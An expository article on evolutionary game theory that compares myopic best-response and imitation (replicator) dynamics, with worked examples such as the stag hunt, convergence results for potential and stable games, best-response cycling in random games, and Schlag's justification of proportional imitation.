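# Myopic best response and imitation in evolutionary games: how the rule for changing strategy affects the outcome

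## Populations, games and rules for changing strategy

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members repeatedly play the same game and change their strategies by simple rules. In *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sandholm (2007) traces the field to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wanted to explain why animals often settle contests by display instead of fighting. In biology, strategies spread through reproduction, since animals with more successful behaviour leave more offspring. Economists later applied the mathematics to people and firms, which can switch strategies without dying and being replaced. The modeller then has to specify how they switch, and two rules have dominated. Under myopic best response, an agent adopts the strategy with the highest payoff against what the others are doing now. Under imitation, an agent copies what others do, usually taking into account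 how well they are doing.

Myopic best response and imitation both tend to move a population toward strategies with high current payoffs, and in the simplest games they lead to the same outcome. Explaining why, and where the argument no longer applies, requires some formal definitions.

### Games and population states

A two-player game is symmetric if both players can choose from the same strategies and a player's payoff depends only on the two choices, not on who is player one. The game can then be written as a single table, where the entry Aᵢⱼ is the payoff for playing strategy i against strategy j.

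Now let a large number of agents meet at random in pairs to play it. The population state is the list of shares x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xⱼ is the fraction of agents playing strategy j. With two strategies it is a single number between 0 and 1; with three it is a point in a triangle whose corners are the states in which everyone does the same thing. An agent who plays i expects to earn

πᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ,

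the average of the entries in row i, weighted by how common each opponent is. Any game of this kind, in which many small agents each earn something that depends on their own strategy and on the shares, is a population game. Random pairing is only the most common case. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, also uses commuters choosing a road, where nobody meets anybody and the payoff is simply the delay that the traffic causes.

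A state is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by switching alone, so every strategy in use has at least as high a payoff as any other. The equilibrium is strict if any agent who switches alone does worse. In a strict equilibrium everyone plays the same strategy, because all strategies in use at a Nash equilibrium have equal payoffs.

Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium, and many have several, but this does not explain why a population would be at any of them. The traditional justification is that players understand the game and correctly anticipate one another, which is a demanding assumption in a population of thousands. The evolutionary approach replaces this foresight with a process of adjustment based on two assumptions, which Sandholm calls inertia and myopia. Agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally, and when they do, they respond to current payoffs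 without forecasting what others will do next. The assumptions reinforce each other, because current payoffs are a decent guide to future ones when few agents change at once. This is a narrow sense of bounded rationality, since a best responder may optimise flawlessly against the present state but does not consider the future.

### From individual switches to an equation

A revision protocol sets how likely an agent is to switch from one strategy to another, given the payoffs and the population state. The rate at which an agent playing i switches to j is written ρᵢⱼ. Each agent gets opportunities to revise its strategy at random times, and at each one it either switches or keeps its current strategy, according to the protocol.

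To get from individuals to the population, count heads. Of N agents, Nxᵢ are playing i, so during a short time dt about Nxᵢρᵢⱼdt of them leave i for j. Add up everyone arriving at i from elsewhere, subtract everyone leaving, and divide by N and by dt:

ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ ρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. The first term is the inflow into strategy i and the second is the outflow. This equation, called the mean dynamic, describes the expected motion of the population.

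The actual motion is random because chance decides whose clock rings. But Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that, over any fixed stretch of time, a large enough population stays within any chosen margin of the equation's solution, with probability as close to one as desired. Many agents revise during each short interval, each facing nearly the same odds, so the randomness averages out. The result holds only for a fixed stretch of time, and this limit becomes important once agents make mistakes.

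Take best response first. Suppose that clocks ring at an average rate of one per unit of time and that every agent whose clock rings switches to the current best reply, b. Everyone who is not yet playing b flows into it, so ẋ_b = 1 − x_b, while every other strategy only loses players, so ẋᵢ = −xᵢ. In one line:

ẋ = BR(x) − x.

Here BR(x) is the state in which everybody plays the best reply to x (if several strategies tie for best, any mixture of them will do). Gilboa and Matsui introduced the dynamic in 1991, working with paths whose direction at each point is a best response to some state close by. Geometrically, the population heads in a straight line for one corner. As long as the best reply stays the same, the solution given in the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* is

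x(t) = (1 − e⁻ᵗ) b + e⁻ᵗ x(0),

with b now standing for the corner where all play the best reply. The gap to that corner shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time. If some other strategy becomes the best reply along the way, the path bends sharply and makes for a different corner.

The other basic equation is the replicator dynamic:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄).

Here πᵢ is the current payoff to strategy i, and π̄ = Σⱼ xⱼπⱼ is the average payoff across the population. Dividing both sides by xᵢ shows that a strategy's percentage growth rate equals its payoff minus the average. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker wrote down the equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection, but it is also the mean dynamic of a population whose members copy others with higher payoffs, with probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

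The replicator dynamic multiplies each strategy's growth by its share xᵢ, so a strategy that nobody plays stays at zero however well it would pay, and a rare one spreads slowly at first. Neither is true of best response. Under best response only the strategy with the highest payoff grows, at a rate that does not depend on the size of its lead, whereas under the replicator dynamic every strategy in use that pays above average grows.

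### A stag hunt in numbers

The stag hunt is the standard example of a game in which cooperation pays but only if enough others join in. Each hunter can catch a hare alone or go after a stag, which takes company. Let the safe choice pay 2 whatever anyone else does, and let the risky choice pay 1 + 2x, where x is the share of the population taking the risk. (In pairs: a risk-taker earns 3 with another risk-taker and 1 with someone who plays safe.)

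If nobody takes the risk, the risky choice has a payoff of 1 and the safe choice has a payoff of 2. If everybody takes it, the risky choice has a payoff of 3 and the safe choice still has a payoff of 2. Both uniform states are therefore strict equilibria. The two payoffs are equal when 1 + 2x = 2, so x = 1/2 is a third Nash equilibrium. It is unstable because if the share of risk-takers rises slightly above one half, taking the risk becomes the better choice and more players switch to it.

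Under best response, x rises at rate 1 − x when it is above one half and falls at rate x when it is below. Under the replicator dynamic, ẋ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), which is positive when x is above one half and negative when it is below. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which a dynamic leads to it. Leaving aside the threshold itself, the risky equilibrium's basin is every state above one half under both rules, and the safe equilibrium's basin is every state below.

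The two rules differ in timing. From x = 0.6, the share of risk-takers reaches 99% after about 3.7 units of time under best response and about 6.4 under the replicator dynamic. From x = 0.51, the times are 3.9 and 11.0. The absolute times are not very informative, because doubling all the payoffs would double the speed of the replicator dynamic without changing that of best response. The pattern near the threshold does not depend on this scaling. The payoff difference there is tiny, so imitators move away slowly, while best responders move away at full speed. Exactly at the threshold, the population does not move under the replicator dynamic, but the best-response equation has several solutions, as Sandholm points out. The population may stay, leave at once for either side, or wait a while and then leave.

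Two terms common in this literature come from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. In the game above, it is the risky equilibrium, which yields 3 rather than 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-strategy coordination game is the one whose strategy is the better reply when half the population plays each strategy. With the payoffs above, both strategies then earn exactly 2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant and the game cannot show a conflict between the two criteria.

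In Sandholm's version of the stag hunt, hunting hare always yields h, while hunting stag yields s if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. If a share x of the population hunts stag, the average payoff to stag is sx, which exceeds the payoff to hare when x is above h/s. Stag is risk-dominant if s is more than 2h, and hare is risk-dominant if s is less than 2h.

| Safe payoff | Risky payoff | Threshold | Risky payoff at x = 1/2 | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant |
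|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 2x | 1/2 | 2 | risky | tie |
| 2 | 3x | 2/3 | 1.5 | risky | safe |
| 2 | 5x | 2/5 | 2.5 | risky | risky |

In the middle row, everyone would be better off if all hunted stag, yet two thirds of all starting states lead to hare. In a two-strategy coordination game, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the larger basin of attraction.

### Why two strategies cannot separate the rules

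The two dynamics agree in the stag hunt, as they do in every symmetric two-by-two game. Golman and Page (2009) give a short proof of this in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* and describe the result as well known.

Call the shares x₁ and x₂ = 1 − x₁, and suppose that strategy 1 currently pays more. Under best response, ẋ₁ = 1 − x₁ = x₂. For the replicator dynamic, first work out how far strategy 1 is above average:

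π₁ − π̄ = π₁ − x₁π₁ − x₂π₂ = x₂(π₁ − π₂).

Multiplying by x₁ gives ẋ₁ = x₁x₂(π₁ − π₂). When strategy 1 has the higher payoff and both strategies are in use, the replicator and best-response speeds are both positive, and they differ only by the positive factor x₁(π₁ − π₂), the ratio of the replicator speed to the best-response speed. When strategy 2 has the higher payoff, the same argument with the labels exchanged shows that both dynamics move the other way. Since the state is a point on a line, two motions that always agree in direction lead to the same equilibrium from the same starting point, so the basins coincide.

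The argument does not require payoffs to come from random pairing, so it also applies to commuters choosing between two roads. It does assume that both strategies are present. In a prisoner's dilemma where everyone cooperates, defection has the higher payoff, but imitators keep cooperating because they have no defector to copy, while best responders start defecting at once. If even one player defects, both rules move the population toward defection.

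It also assumes that the population moves smoothly. In the hawk-dove game, a hawk earns 2 against a dove and −1 against another hawk, while a dove earns 1 against a dove and 0 against a hawk. The two strategies earn the same when half the population are hawks, and both equations lead to that state. But if everybody revises at the same instant, starting from 40% hawks, hawks earn 0.8 and doves 0.6, so best responders all become hawks, then all become doves, and so on forever. If everyone instead copies the strategy that earns more, they also all become hawks, but they stay hawks because no dove is left to copy. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) proves that for any two-strategy game of this anti-coordination type, there are protocols, including imitative ones, that make the dynamics chaotic in discrete time, which cannot happen with an ordinary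 differential equation for a single share.

When one large population adjusts smoothly, a third strategy is one thing that can make the rules lead to different outcomes. With two strategies the state moves along a line, so payoffs determine its direction. With three it moves in a triangle, where many directions are compatible with moving toward higher payoffs, and the protocol determines which one the population takes. In a coordination game from Sandholm, the three strategies pay x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃. At shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the payoffs are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the average is 0.68. Best responders all switch to strategy 3, so strategy 2 shrinks at a rate of 0.4. Under the replicator dynamic, strategy 2 grows at a rate of 0.048 because its payoff is above average. Whether such differences lead to a different outcome depends on the game, but the proof for two strategies no longer rules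 it out. That proof also doesn't apply when two separate populations play different roles, even with two strategies each, because the state is then a pair of numbers. In matching pennies, where one side wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, Golman and Page note that best responders settle at the mixed equilibrium while the replicator dynamic cycles.

Random mistakes are another source of differences between rules. The proof covers how a population drifts, but not how easily mistakes carry it across a threshold against that drift, which can depend on the rule even when the basins of attraction are identical.

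In a small population, luck no longer averages out, and each agent's choice affects the mix of strategies that others face. Among five hunters, a stag hunter has one fewer stag hunter to meet than a hare hunter does. Comparing one's payoff with a more successful neighbour's is therefore different from calculating what one would get by switching. Local interaction also makes the two calculations differ. If agents play only with their neighbours, they don't all respond to the same x, and a strategy that gives a neighbour a high payoff may give a low one to an agent who copies it.

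### Three questions about a dynamic

Much apparent disagreement over whether the rule matters comes from running together three questions.

A dynamic has Nash stationarity if its rest points, the states where the population can stay put, are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game. Best response has this property. The replicator dynamic does not, because it also rests at every corner, where everyone plays the same strategy, including all-cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. More exactly, Sandholm shows that it rests wherever the state would be an equilibrium if the unused strategies did not exist. The rest points that are not Nash equilibria are unstable, and no path that starts with every strategy present converges to one. A population can still stay near them for a long time, because motion close to a rest point is slow.

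Where a population goes from a given start depends on the basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium. Knowing the equilibria and which of them are stable is not enough to identify these basins. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and nearly all the dynamics in use make strict equilibria stable. But Golman and Page stress that a stable equilibrium can have an arbitrarily small basin. For example, in a stag hunt where the payoff is 2 for hunting hare and 2.02x for hunting stag, with x the share of stag hunters, all-stag is a strict equilibrium, but only starts with more than 99% stag hunters lead to it.

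Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a finite population whose agents occasionally make mistakes, modelled as random "mutations" that can occur in every period. Eventually enough mistakes coincide to move the population out of any equilibrium, so it visits all of them infinitely often, and the long-run fraction of time it spends in each state no longer depends on where it began. A state is stochastically stable if this fraction has a positive limit as the rate of mistakes goes to zero. Often only one equilibrium is stochastically stable, and in the simplest models one finds it by counting how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to get from each equilibrium to the others.

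*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) uses "long run" for the time a population takes to reach an equilibrium determined by its starting point. It uses "ultralong run" for the period in which shocks move the population from one equilibrium to another until history no longer matters. The "long run equilibria" of Mailath and colleagues belong to the ultralong run in this vocabulary. Kurtz's theorem covers only a fixed stretch of time, so it does not describe the ultralong run. In a stag hunt with simultaneous, independent mistakes, the chance of leaving an equilibrium in a given period shrinks exponentially with the size of the population, so the wait can be extremely long. Sandholm concludes that, except in applications with very long horizons, modellers would often do better with predictions that depend on where the population started.

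## The case for myopic best response

Myopic best response is older than game theory. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot considered two proprietors who sell the same good. He reasoned that neither can directly influence the other's output, so each can only take the rival's output as given and choose his own.

Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. A proprietor whose rival sells q then does best to sell 6 − q/2. If the first starts alone at 6, the second responds with 3, the first cuts back to 4.5, and the second goes up to 3.75. Their outputs approach 4 each, the only pair at which neither would change output. Neither proprietor has to work out that pair in advance or believe that the other is rational. Cournot knew that such adjustment could also lead away from an equilibrium. According to the HET Website,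 a site on the history of economic thought, he drew one diagram of a stable equilibrium and one of an unstable one.

George Brown added memory in 1951 with a process called fictitious play. As Monderer and Sela (1997), in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions*, define it, each player assumes that an opponent draws actions from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from the opponent's past play, and chooses a best reply to the estimate. If x̄ₙ is the record of play after n rounds and b is the next choice, the record changes by

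x̄ₙ₊₁ − x̄ₙ = (b − x̄ₙ)/(n + 1).

The average of play over past rounds moves toward the best reply in steps that shrink as the history grows. The best-response equation describes the same movement without the shrinking steps, but for an average over people. In continuous time, the two processes follow the same paths at different speeds.

Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, extended the idea to large populations and defended it by analogy with price theory. A buyer in a competitive market doesn't need to know the structure of the economy or what other buyers believe, because prices carry the relevant information and one buyer is too small to move them. In a large population, the state serves the same purpose as prices. An anonymous agent among very many cannot provoke retaliation, so it has no reason to calculate how others will react. Because agents revise their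 strategies gradually, current payoffs remain a fair guide to the near future.

The argument from population size is stronger than the argument from gradual change. If agents revise once a month on average, about 63% of them will have had a chance to revise within a month, so an agent who must keep a strategy for that long may end up facing a very different population. Agents lose little by being myopic if they can revise again soon or care mainly about the near future. They lose nothing when the population is converging to a strict equilibrium, because of the geometry of the dynamic.

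### Straight lines and the improvement principle

In the earlier coordination game, whose three strategies pay x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃, a population with starting shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 moves in a straight line toward strategy 3. After 0.69 units of time, half the population has revised, and the shares are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.65. The shares of strategies 1 and 2 are still in the ratio of 3 to 4, although strategy 2 pays more than twice as much as strategy 1 throughout. Best responders abandon every inferior strategy at the same percentage rate, whatever it pays.

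The population changes direction only if another strategy catches up with the current best reply. Monderer and Sela proved a restriction on when this can happen in fictitious play, which they call the improvement principle. Viossat (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*, gives the version for the best-response dynamic. Suppose that b is the only best reply at the state x, and that the population heads for b until some strategy c catches up. The state by then is a mixture, λx + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1. Payoffs under random pairing are averages, so the payoff of c minus that of b is now

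λ[π_c(x) − π_b(x)] + (1 − λ)[A_cb − A_bb].

The first bracket is negative because b was the best reply at x. If c now earns as much as b, the second bracket must be positive, so c earns more against b than b earns against itself.

No strategy can do that if b is a strict equilibrium. So once the strategy of a strict equilibrium is the unique best reply, it remains so, and the population goes all the way to that equilibrium. An agent who could foresee the entire path would choose the same strategy as a myopic one. The proof relies on payoffs that are linear in the shares, so it doesn't automatically extend to games such as road congestion.

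### Where best responders reach equilibrium

Best response has Nash stationarity because the state can remain unchanged only if it is a best reply to itself. This appeals strongly to economists who regard Nash equilibrium as the natural prediction. Unlike pure imitation, best response never gets stuck at a state merely because nobody has tried the alternative.

Rest points are of limited interest if the population never gets to them, and here the results depend on the class of game. The easiest class is that of potential games, in which a single function f of the population state captures everyone's incentives. The payoff to each strategy is the rate at which f rises as more people adopt that strategy. Models of traffic congestion often have this form, as do games in which all players receive the same payoff. Along a best-response path, f changes at the rate

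Σᵢ πᵢ ẋᵢ = π_b − π̄,

which is the best available payoff minus the average. It is positive until nobody can gain by switching, so the population climbs f until it reaches Nash equilibrium. Many other rules climb f too, since all this takes is for agents to move, on balance, toward better strategies.

Stable games are a harder test. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, define them by the condition

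(y − x)·(π(y) − π(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

In a stable game, when some agents switch strategies, the payoffs of the strategies they adopt rise less than the payoffs of the strategies they abandon. Crowding has this effect. Stable games include zero-sum games and wars of attrition, in which two players wait for a prize and the more patient one gets it. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that best response leads to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point in every stable game.

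The argument for best response uses G = π_b − π̄, the gain an average agent would make by switching to the best reply. If payoffs were fixed, G would shrink at rate G as agents switched. Payoffs change with the shares, but the definition of a stable game ensures that this adds a zero or negative term to the rate of change of G, so G falls at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. In zero-sum games the extra term is zero, which explains why best responders converge in matching pennies, while the replicator dynamic keeps cycling. Convergence is harder to guarantee in stable games than in potential games. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a rule that always moves toward higher payoffs on average but fails to converge in some stable games.

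Monderer and Sela list further classes of games in which fictitious play converges, including those solvable by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. They also prove that continuous-time fictitious play converges in games without ties where one player has two strategies and the other has three. Ulrich Berger later extended this result to games where one player has two strategies and the other has any number.

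Cournot's own setting belongs to another class, games of strategic substitutes, because each firm wants to produce less when the others produce more. In this setting, the timing of revisions can determine whether outputs converge to equilibrium. Suppose the example has three firms, a price of 12 minus total output, and starting outputs of zero. If all three firms revise at once, each jumps to 6, then drops to zero because the other two are selling 12 in total, and the cycle repeats forever. If they revise one at a time, their outputs are 6, 3 and 1.5 after the first round and then approach the equilibrium of 3 each.

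Kukushkin (2004), in *Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation*, proves a general result of this kind for finite games in which each player chooses a number and is affected by the others' numbers only through their sum. Under any one of three conditions on how incentives vary with that sum, every sequence of one-at-a-time best responses leads to a Nash equilibrium. Strategic substitutes satisfy one of these conditions. The firms don't need to agree on an order, as long as each has some chance of revising and some chance of staying put in every period. Sooner or later they will happen to revise one at a time for long enough to reach equilibrium. Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006), in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, explain such results by showing that these games have a weakened form of potential. Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement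 in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, shows that cycles are also absent under some other ways of aggregating the players' choices.

### Information, ties and smoothed choice

A best responder has to know the current payoff of every strategy. Someone who knows the payoff table and can observe the shares can work this out, even for strategies that nobody uses, but someone who knows only their own past experience cannot. *Best reply correspondence and dynamics* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2013) defends best response while accepting this limit. It presents best response as a model of highly rational and well-informed people, who might not drift toward better strategies as gradually as other dynamics assume, and adds that this model gives sharper predictions. This argument is reasonable for professional traders but weaker for large populations of inattentive people.

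The second difficulty is that best responders react as strongly to a tiny payoff difference as to a large one. Take the stag hunt where the safe choice pays 2 and the risky one pays 1 + 2x, where x is the share of risk-takers. Under best response, a population that starts with 51% risk-takers has 82% after one unit of time, and one that starts with 49% has 18%. Under the replicator dynamic, the figures are about 51.6% and 48.4%. Sandholm (2005), in *Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics*, objects that with such a rule a slight error about the starting point can ruin even a short-term prediction.

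Logit choice smooths out the jump. A revising agent picks strategy i with probability

exp(πᵢ/η) / Σⱼ exp(πⱼ/η),

where η measures noise. With η near zero this is almost best response, and with η very large it is almost a random pick. At η = 0.25, an agent who revises when 51% take the risk will take it too with probability 0.52, where a best responder would do so with certainty. Each starting state then has a single path, even the tie at one half, where exact best response allows several.

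With smoothing, the rest points are no longer Nash equilibria. In this stag hunt with η = 0.25, the risky equilibrium becomes a state in which 97.9% take the risk. At η = 0.5 and above, both conventions disappear and the population settles at an even split. Sandholm points out that such discrepancies are small when the noise is small. But even modest noise can change the kind of outcome. In one game from *Evolutionary games on graphs*, exact best responders cycle forever, while logit choosers with a noise level of 0.1 come to rest.

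Sandholm's other remedy, pairwise comparison, requires agents to know only two payoffs instead of all of them. A revising agent picks one alternative at random, compares its payoff with that of the current strategy, and switches only if the alternative pays more, with a probability that rises with the difference. Small changes in payoffs therefore have small effects. The simplest version comes from M. J. Smith's research on highway traffic. Pairwise comparison also keeps Nash stationarity. Agents never leave a strategy that pays the most, so when the population is at rest, no one can be switching to such a strategy either. Agents using a worse strategy would sometimes switch to it, so there can't be any.

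Pairwise comparison converges to equilibrium in potential games, and its simplest version also does so in stable games. It supports the broader idea that people evaluate strategies directly, without needing to see someone else use them. It lacks the straight-line paths of best response, and with a hundred strategies an agent may need many draws to find the best one. The agent must also still find out the payoff of an untried strategy.

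### How often best response cycles

If b is not an equilibrium strategy, the population can change direction under the improvement principle, and it may keep doing so. Gilboa and Matsui built a game with three strategies, left, centre and right, whose only Nash equilibrium mixes all three. Starting anywhere else, the population approaches a triangular cycle. From shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, it moves towards everyone playing right until the shares are 0.16, 0.2 and 0.64, then towards centre until they are 0.04, 0.8 and 0.16, and then towards left until it returns to its starting point after about 2.8 units of time. Gilboa and Matsui argued that if the adjustment process is reasonable, Nash equilibrium may be the wrong tool for predicting how large populations behave.

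That reply is harder to accept for a family of games from Viossat, in which best responders can miss a strict equilibrium. In one of these games, three strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with a gain of 0.1 for winning and a loss of 1 for losing. A fourth strategy earns −0.2 against each of these and 0 against itself, while the first three earn −0.1 against it. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play the fourth strategy, and it is strict. But the best reply to any one of the other three is the next strategy in the circle. By the improvement principle, a population that starts out circling never turns to the fourth strategy, whose share shrinks toward zero. The replicator dynamic also eliminates the fourth strategy from starting points near the cycle, so the example gives no reason to prefer imitation.

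To find out how common cycles are, researchers draw payoffs at random. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study two players with n strategies each who take turns playing the best reply to the other's last choice. Every strategy has exactly one best reply, so play must end in a loop. A loop of length two, one strategy for each player, is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. For large n, the results depend heavily on how the two players' payoffs are related:

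| Payoffs of the two players | Expected number of pure equilibria | Expected number of loops, equilibria included | Longest loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | ½ log n | order √n |
| Symmetric game | about 2 | ¾ log n | order √n |
| Zero-sum | almost 0 | ½ log n | order √n |
| Identical | about n/2 | about n/2 | 2 |

When payoffs are independent, a large game has about a 63% chance of having at least one pure equilibrium, but the players may not find it. Heinrich, Jang, Mungo and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, analyse the chance that play from a random start ends in a loop of a given length. The chance that it ends in an equilibrium is about 48% when each player has ten strategies and 17% when each has a hundred, and it keeps falling roughly as √(π/n), where n is the number of strategies per player.

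These figures overstate the problem for the population dynamic. Only about one in 9,000 random zero-sum games with ten strategies per player has a pure equilibrium, so two people taking turns nearly always cycle. But two large populations that adjust gradually converge in every one of these games, because they can settle on a mixture. Independent payoffs are also an unusual assumption, since real interactions tend to contain some common interest. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for games in which the two players' payoffs coincide with probability p at each outcome and are otherwise independent. For any p above zero, best response reaches a pure equilibrium with high probability once the game is large.

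The order of moves also matters. Heinrich and colleagues found that players who move in a fixed rotation rarely reach a pure equilibrium in large games, even if there is one. Others have shown that players who move in a random order usually do reach one when there are many players with two strategies each.

Cycling also occurs under other learning rules. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer simulated several rules, including the replicator dynamic, in random two-player games and found that a game's best-reply cycles predict whether those rules converge. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that a repeating sequence of pure choices is stable under best response if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

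## The case for imitation

In a large population, few people have the information that best response requires, and collecting it may take more effort than a better choice is worth. Copying takes less effort. For example, someone new to a town can choose a route to work by asking a neighbour which way they drive and how long it takes, without a map or a traffic count.

The agents in Loginov's *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) don't know the game, the current population state or even the full list of strategies, and they remember only their latest payoff. They can't work out a best response, but they can still copy someone they observe, and the case for imitation depends on how well they can do this way.

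### Three ways of copying

In the simplest models, an agent with a chance to revise its strategy meets another member of the population at random. That member plays strategy j with probability xⱼ, so the agent sees common strategies more often without knowing how common they are. Whether the agent then copies strategy j depends on which payoffs it takes into account.

*Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (Björnerstedt and Weibull, 1996) describes a protocol driven by dissatisfaction. The less an agent earns, the more likely it is to give up its strategy, and it then copies whomever it meets, regardless of that agent's payoff. Under Josef Hofbauer's protocol, imitation of success, an agent ignores its own payoff and is more likely to copy another agent the more that agent earns. Karl Schlag's protocol, pairwise proportional imitation, uses both payoffs. An agent never copies someone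 who earns less, and copies someone who earns more with a probability proportional to the difference.

| Protocol | Rate of switching from i to j | Payoffs the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction | xⱼ(K − πᵢ) | its own |
| Imitation of success | xⱼ(πⱼ − L) | the other person's |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊ | both |
| Best response | 1 if j is the best reply, otherwise 0 | those of all strategies |

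Here K is a constant at least as high as every payoff in the game, L is a constant at least as low as every payoff, and [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

All three copying protocols produce the replicator dynamic. For pairwise proportional imitation, start with the mean dynamic, inflow minus outflow, and put in the switching rates:

ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊.

Both sums contain the factor xᵢxⱼ, so they combine into one:

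ẋᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ([πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊).

For each j, at most one of the two brackets is above zero. If i pays more, the difference between them is πᵢ − πⱼ, and if j pays more it is −(πⱼ − πᵢ), which is the same thing. Therefore

ẋᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

because the shares add up to one. For dissatisfaction the algebra is shorter still. The inflow is xᵢ(K − π̄), the outflow is xᵢ(K − πᵢ), and K cancels.

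The derivation uses each strategy's average payoff, which an agent who has just met one opponent doesn't know. But Loginov points out that agents who compare single realised payoffs also generate the replicator dynamic, provided they switch in proportion to the difference. Good and bad luck average out because the formula is linear in payoffs. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) gives an elementary proof that starts from a finite population whose members compare payoffs in this way.

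Imitation can produce the replicator dynamic without anyone calculating a switching probability proportional to a payoff difference. In a model by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, which Weibull (1998) summarises in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, each person has an aspiration level and copies a random other person when their own payoff falls below it. If aspirations are spread evenly over the range of possible payoffs, the fraction of people who are disappointed falls linearly as payoffs rise, which again gives the replicator dynamic.

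Still, these are only some of the possible imitation protocols. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) argues that economists inherited the replicator dynamic from biology and only later reinterpreted it as imitation. A modeller who started from how people might copy one another would arrive just as naturally at dynamics that favour rare strategies, or common ones, regardless of payoff. If agents make rare mistakes, two copying protocols can even select opposite equilibria of the same coordination game. A defence of imitation therefore has to explain why agents should copy in one way rather than another.

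### Why copy in proportion?

*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996, published in final form in 1998) offers such an explanation. Agents face a multi-armed bandit, which is a set of actions that each yield a random payoff from a fixed distribution. They don't know the distributions, only the lowest and highest possible payoff. In each round, every agent chooses an action, receives a payoff, sees the action and payoff of one other agent, and then forgets everything from earlier rounds. Who sees whom can depend on factors such as location, as long as, in any pair of agents, the first is as likely to see the second as the second is to see the first.

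A rule specifies what the agent does next, given the two actions and the two payoffs. Schlag requires a good rule to be improving, meaning that it never lowers expected payoffs from one round to the next, in any bandit and at any population state. The expectation is that of a newcomer who takes over the position of a randomly chosen member. If everybody follows an improving rule, the population's expected average payoff also never falls.

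An improving rule has to be imitative, meaning that an agent switches only to actions it has seen. Suppose a rule sometimes sends an agent to an action it has neither used nor seen. The rule then lowers the agent's expected payoff in a bandit where the agent's own action and the observed one have the same good average payoff and all other actions always yield the minimum. This argument depends on requiring the rule to perform well in every bandit. An agent with reason to think untried actions are often good might sensibly experiment.

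Copying whenever the other person did better is not an improving rule. Suppose action A always pays 3, and action B pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so B pays 4 on average. When an A-player and a B-player see each other, the B-player has done worse 60% of the time. More people therefore leave B than join it, and a large population ends up playing A, the inferior action.

Proportional imitation corrects this by giving large differences more weight. With payoffs between 0 and 10, the agent copies with a probability equal to one tenth of the difference in payoffs. An A-player who sees a payoff of 10 switches with probability 0.7, so the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A B-player who got nothing and sees a payoff of 3 switches with probability 0.3, so the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The net movement toward B is 0.10, which is one tenth of the difference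 between the average payoffs.

Schlag proves that under every improving rule, the probability of switching from one action to another minus the probability of switching back must be proportional to the difference in their observed payoffs. Agents see single draws but want to improve their average payoff, and only a linear response to the draws is sure to favor, on average, the action with the higher average payoff. The constant of proportionality can't exceed one divided by the range of payoffs, since probabilities can't exceed one. If the range is unknown, the only improving rules are ones that leave expected payoffs unchanged, such as never switching.

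The rules with the largest possible constant raise expected payoffs the most in every bandit. Several rules reach this maximum, including suitably scaled versions of dissatisfaction and imitation of success. In the example, dissatisfied A-players who meet a B-player switch with probability 0.7, and dissatisfied B-players who meet an A-player switch with probability 0.6. The net movement is again 0.10, but with much more switching back and forth. Schlag shows that, of the rules that reach the maximum, only proportional imitation never copies someone with a lower payoff. It also produces the least switching and the least variable average payoff in the next round. If everyone in a large population uses it, the shares of the strategies follow a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamic in the short run.

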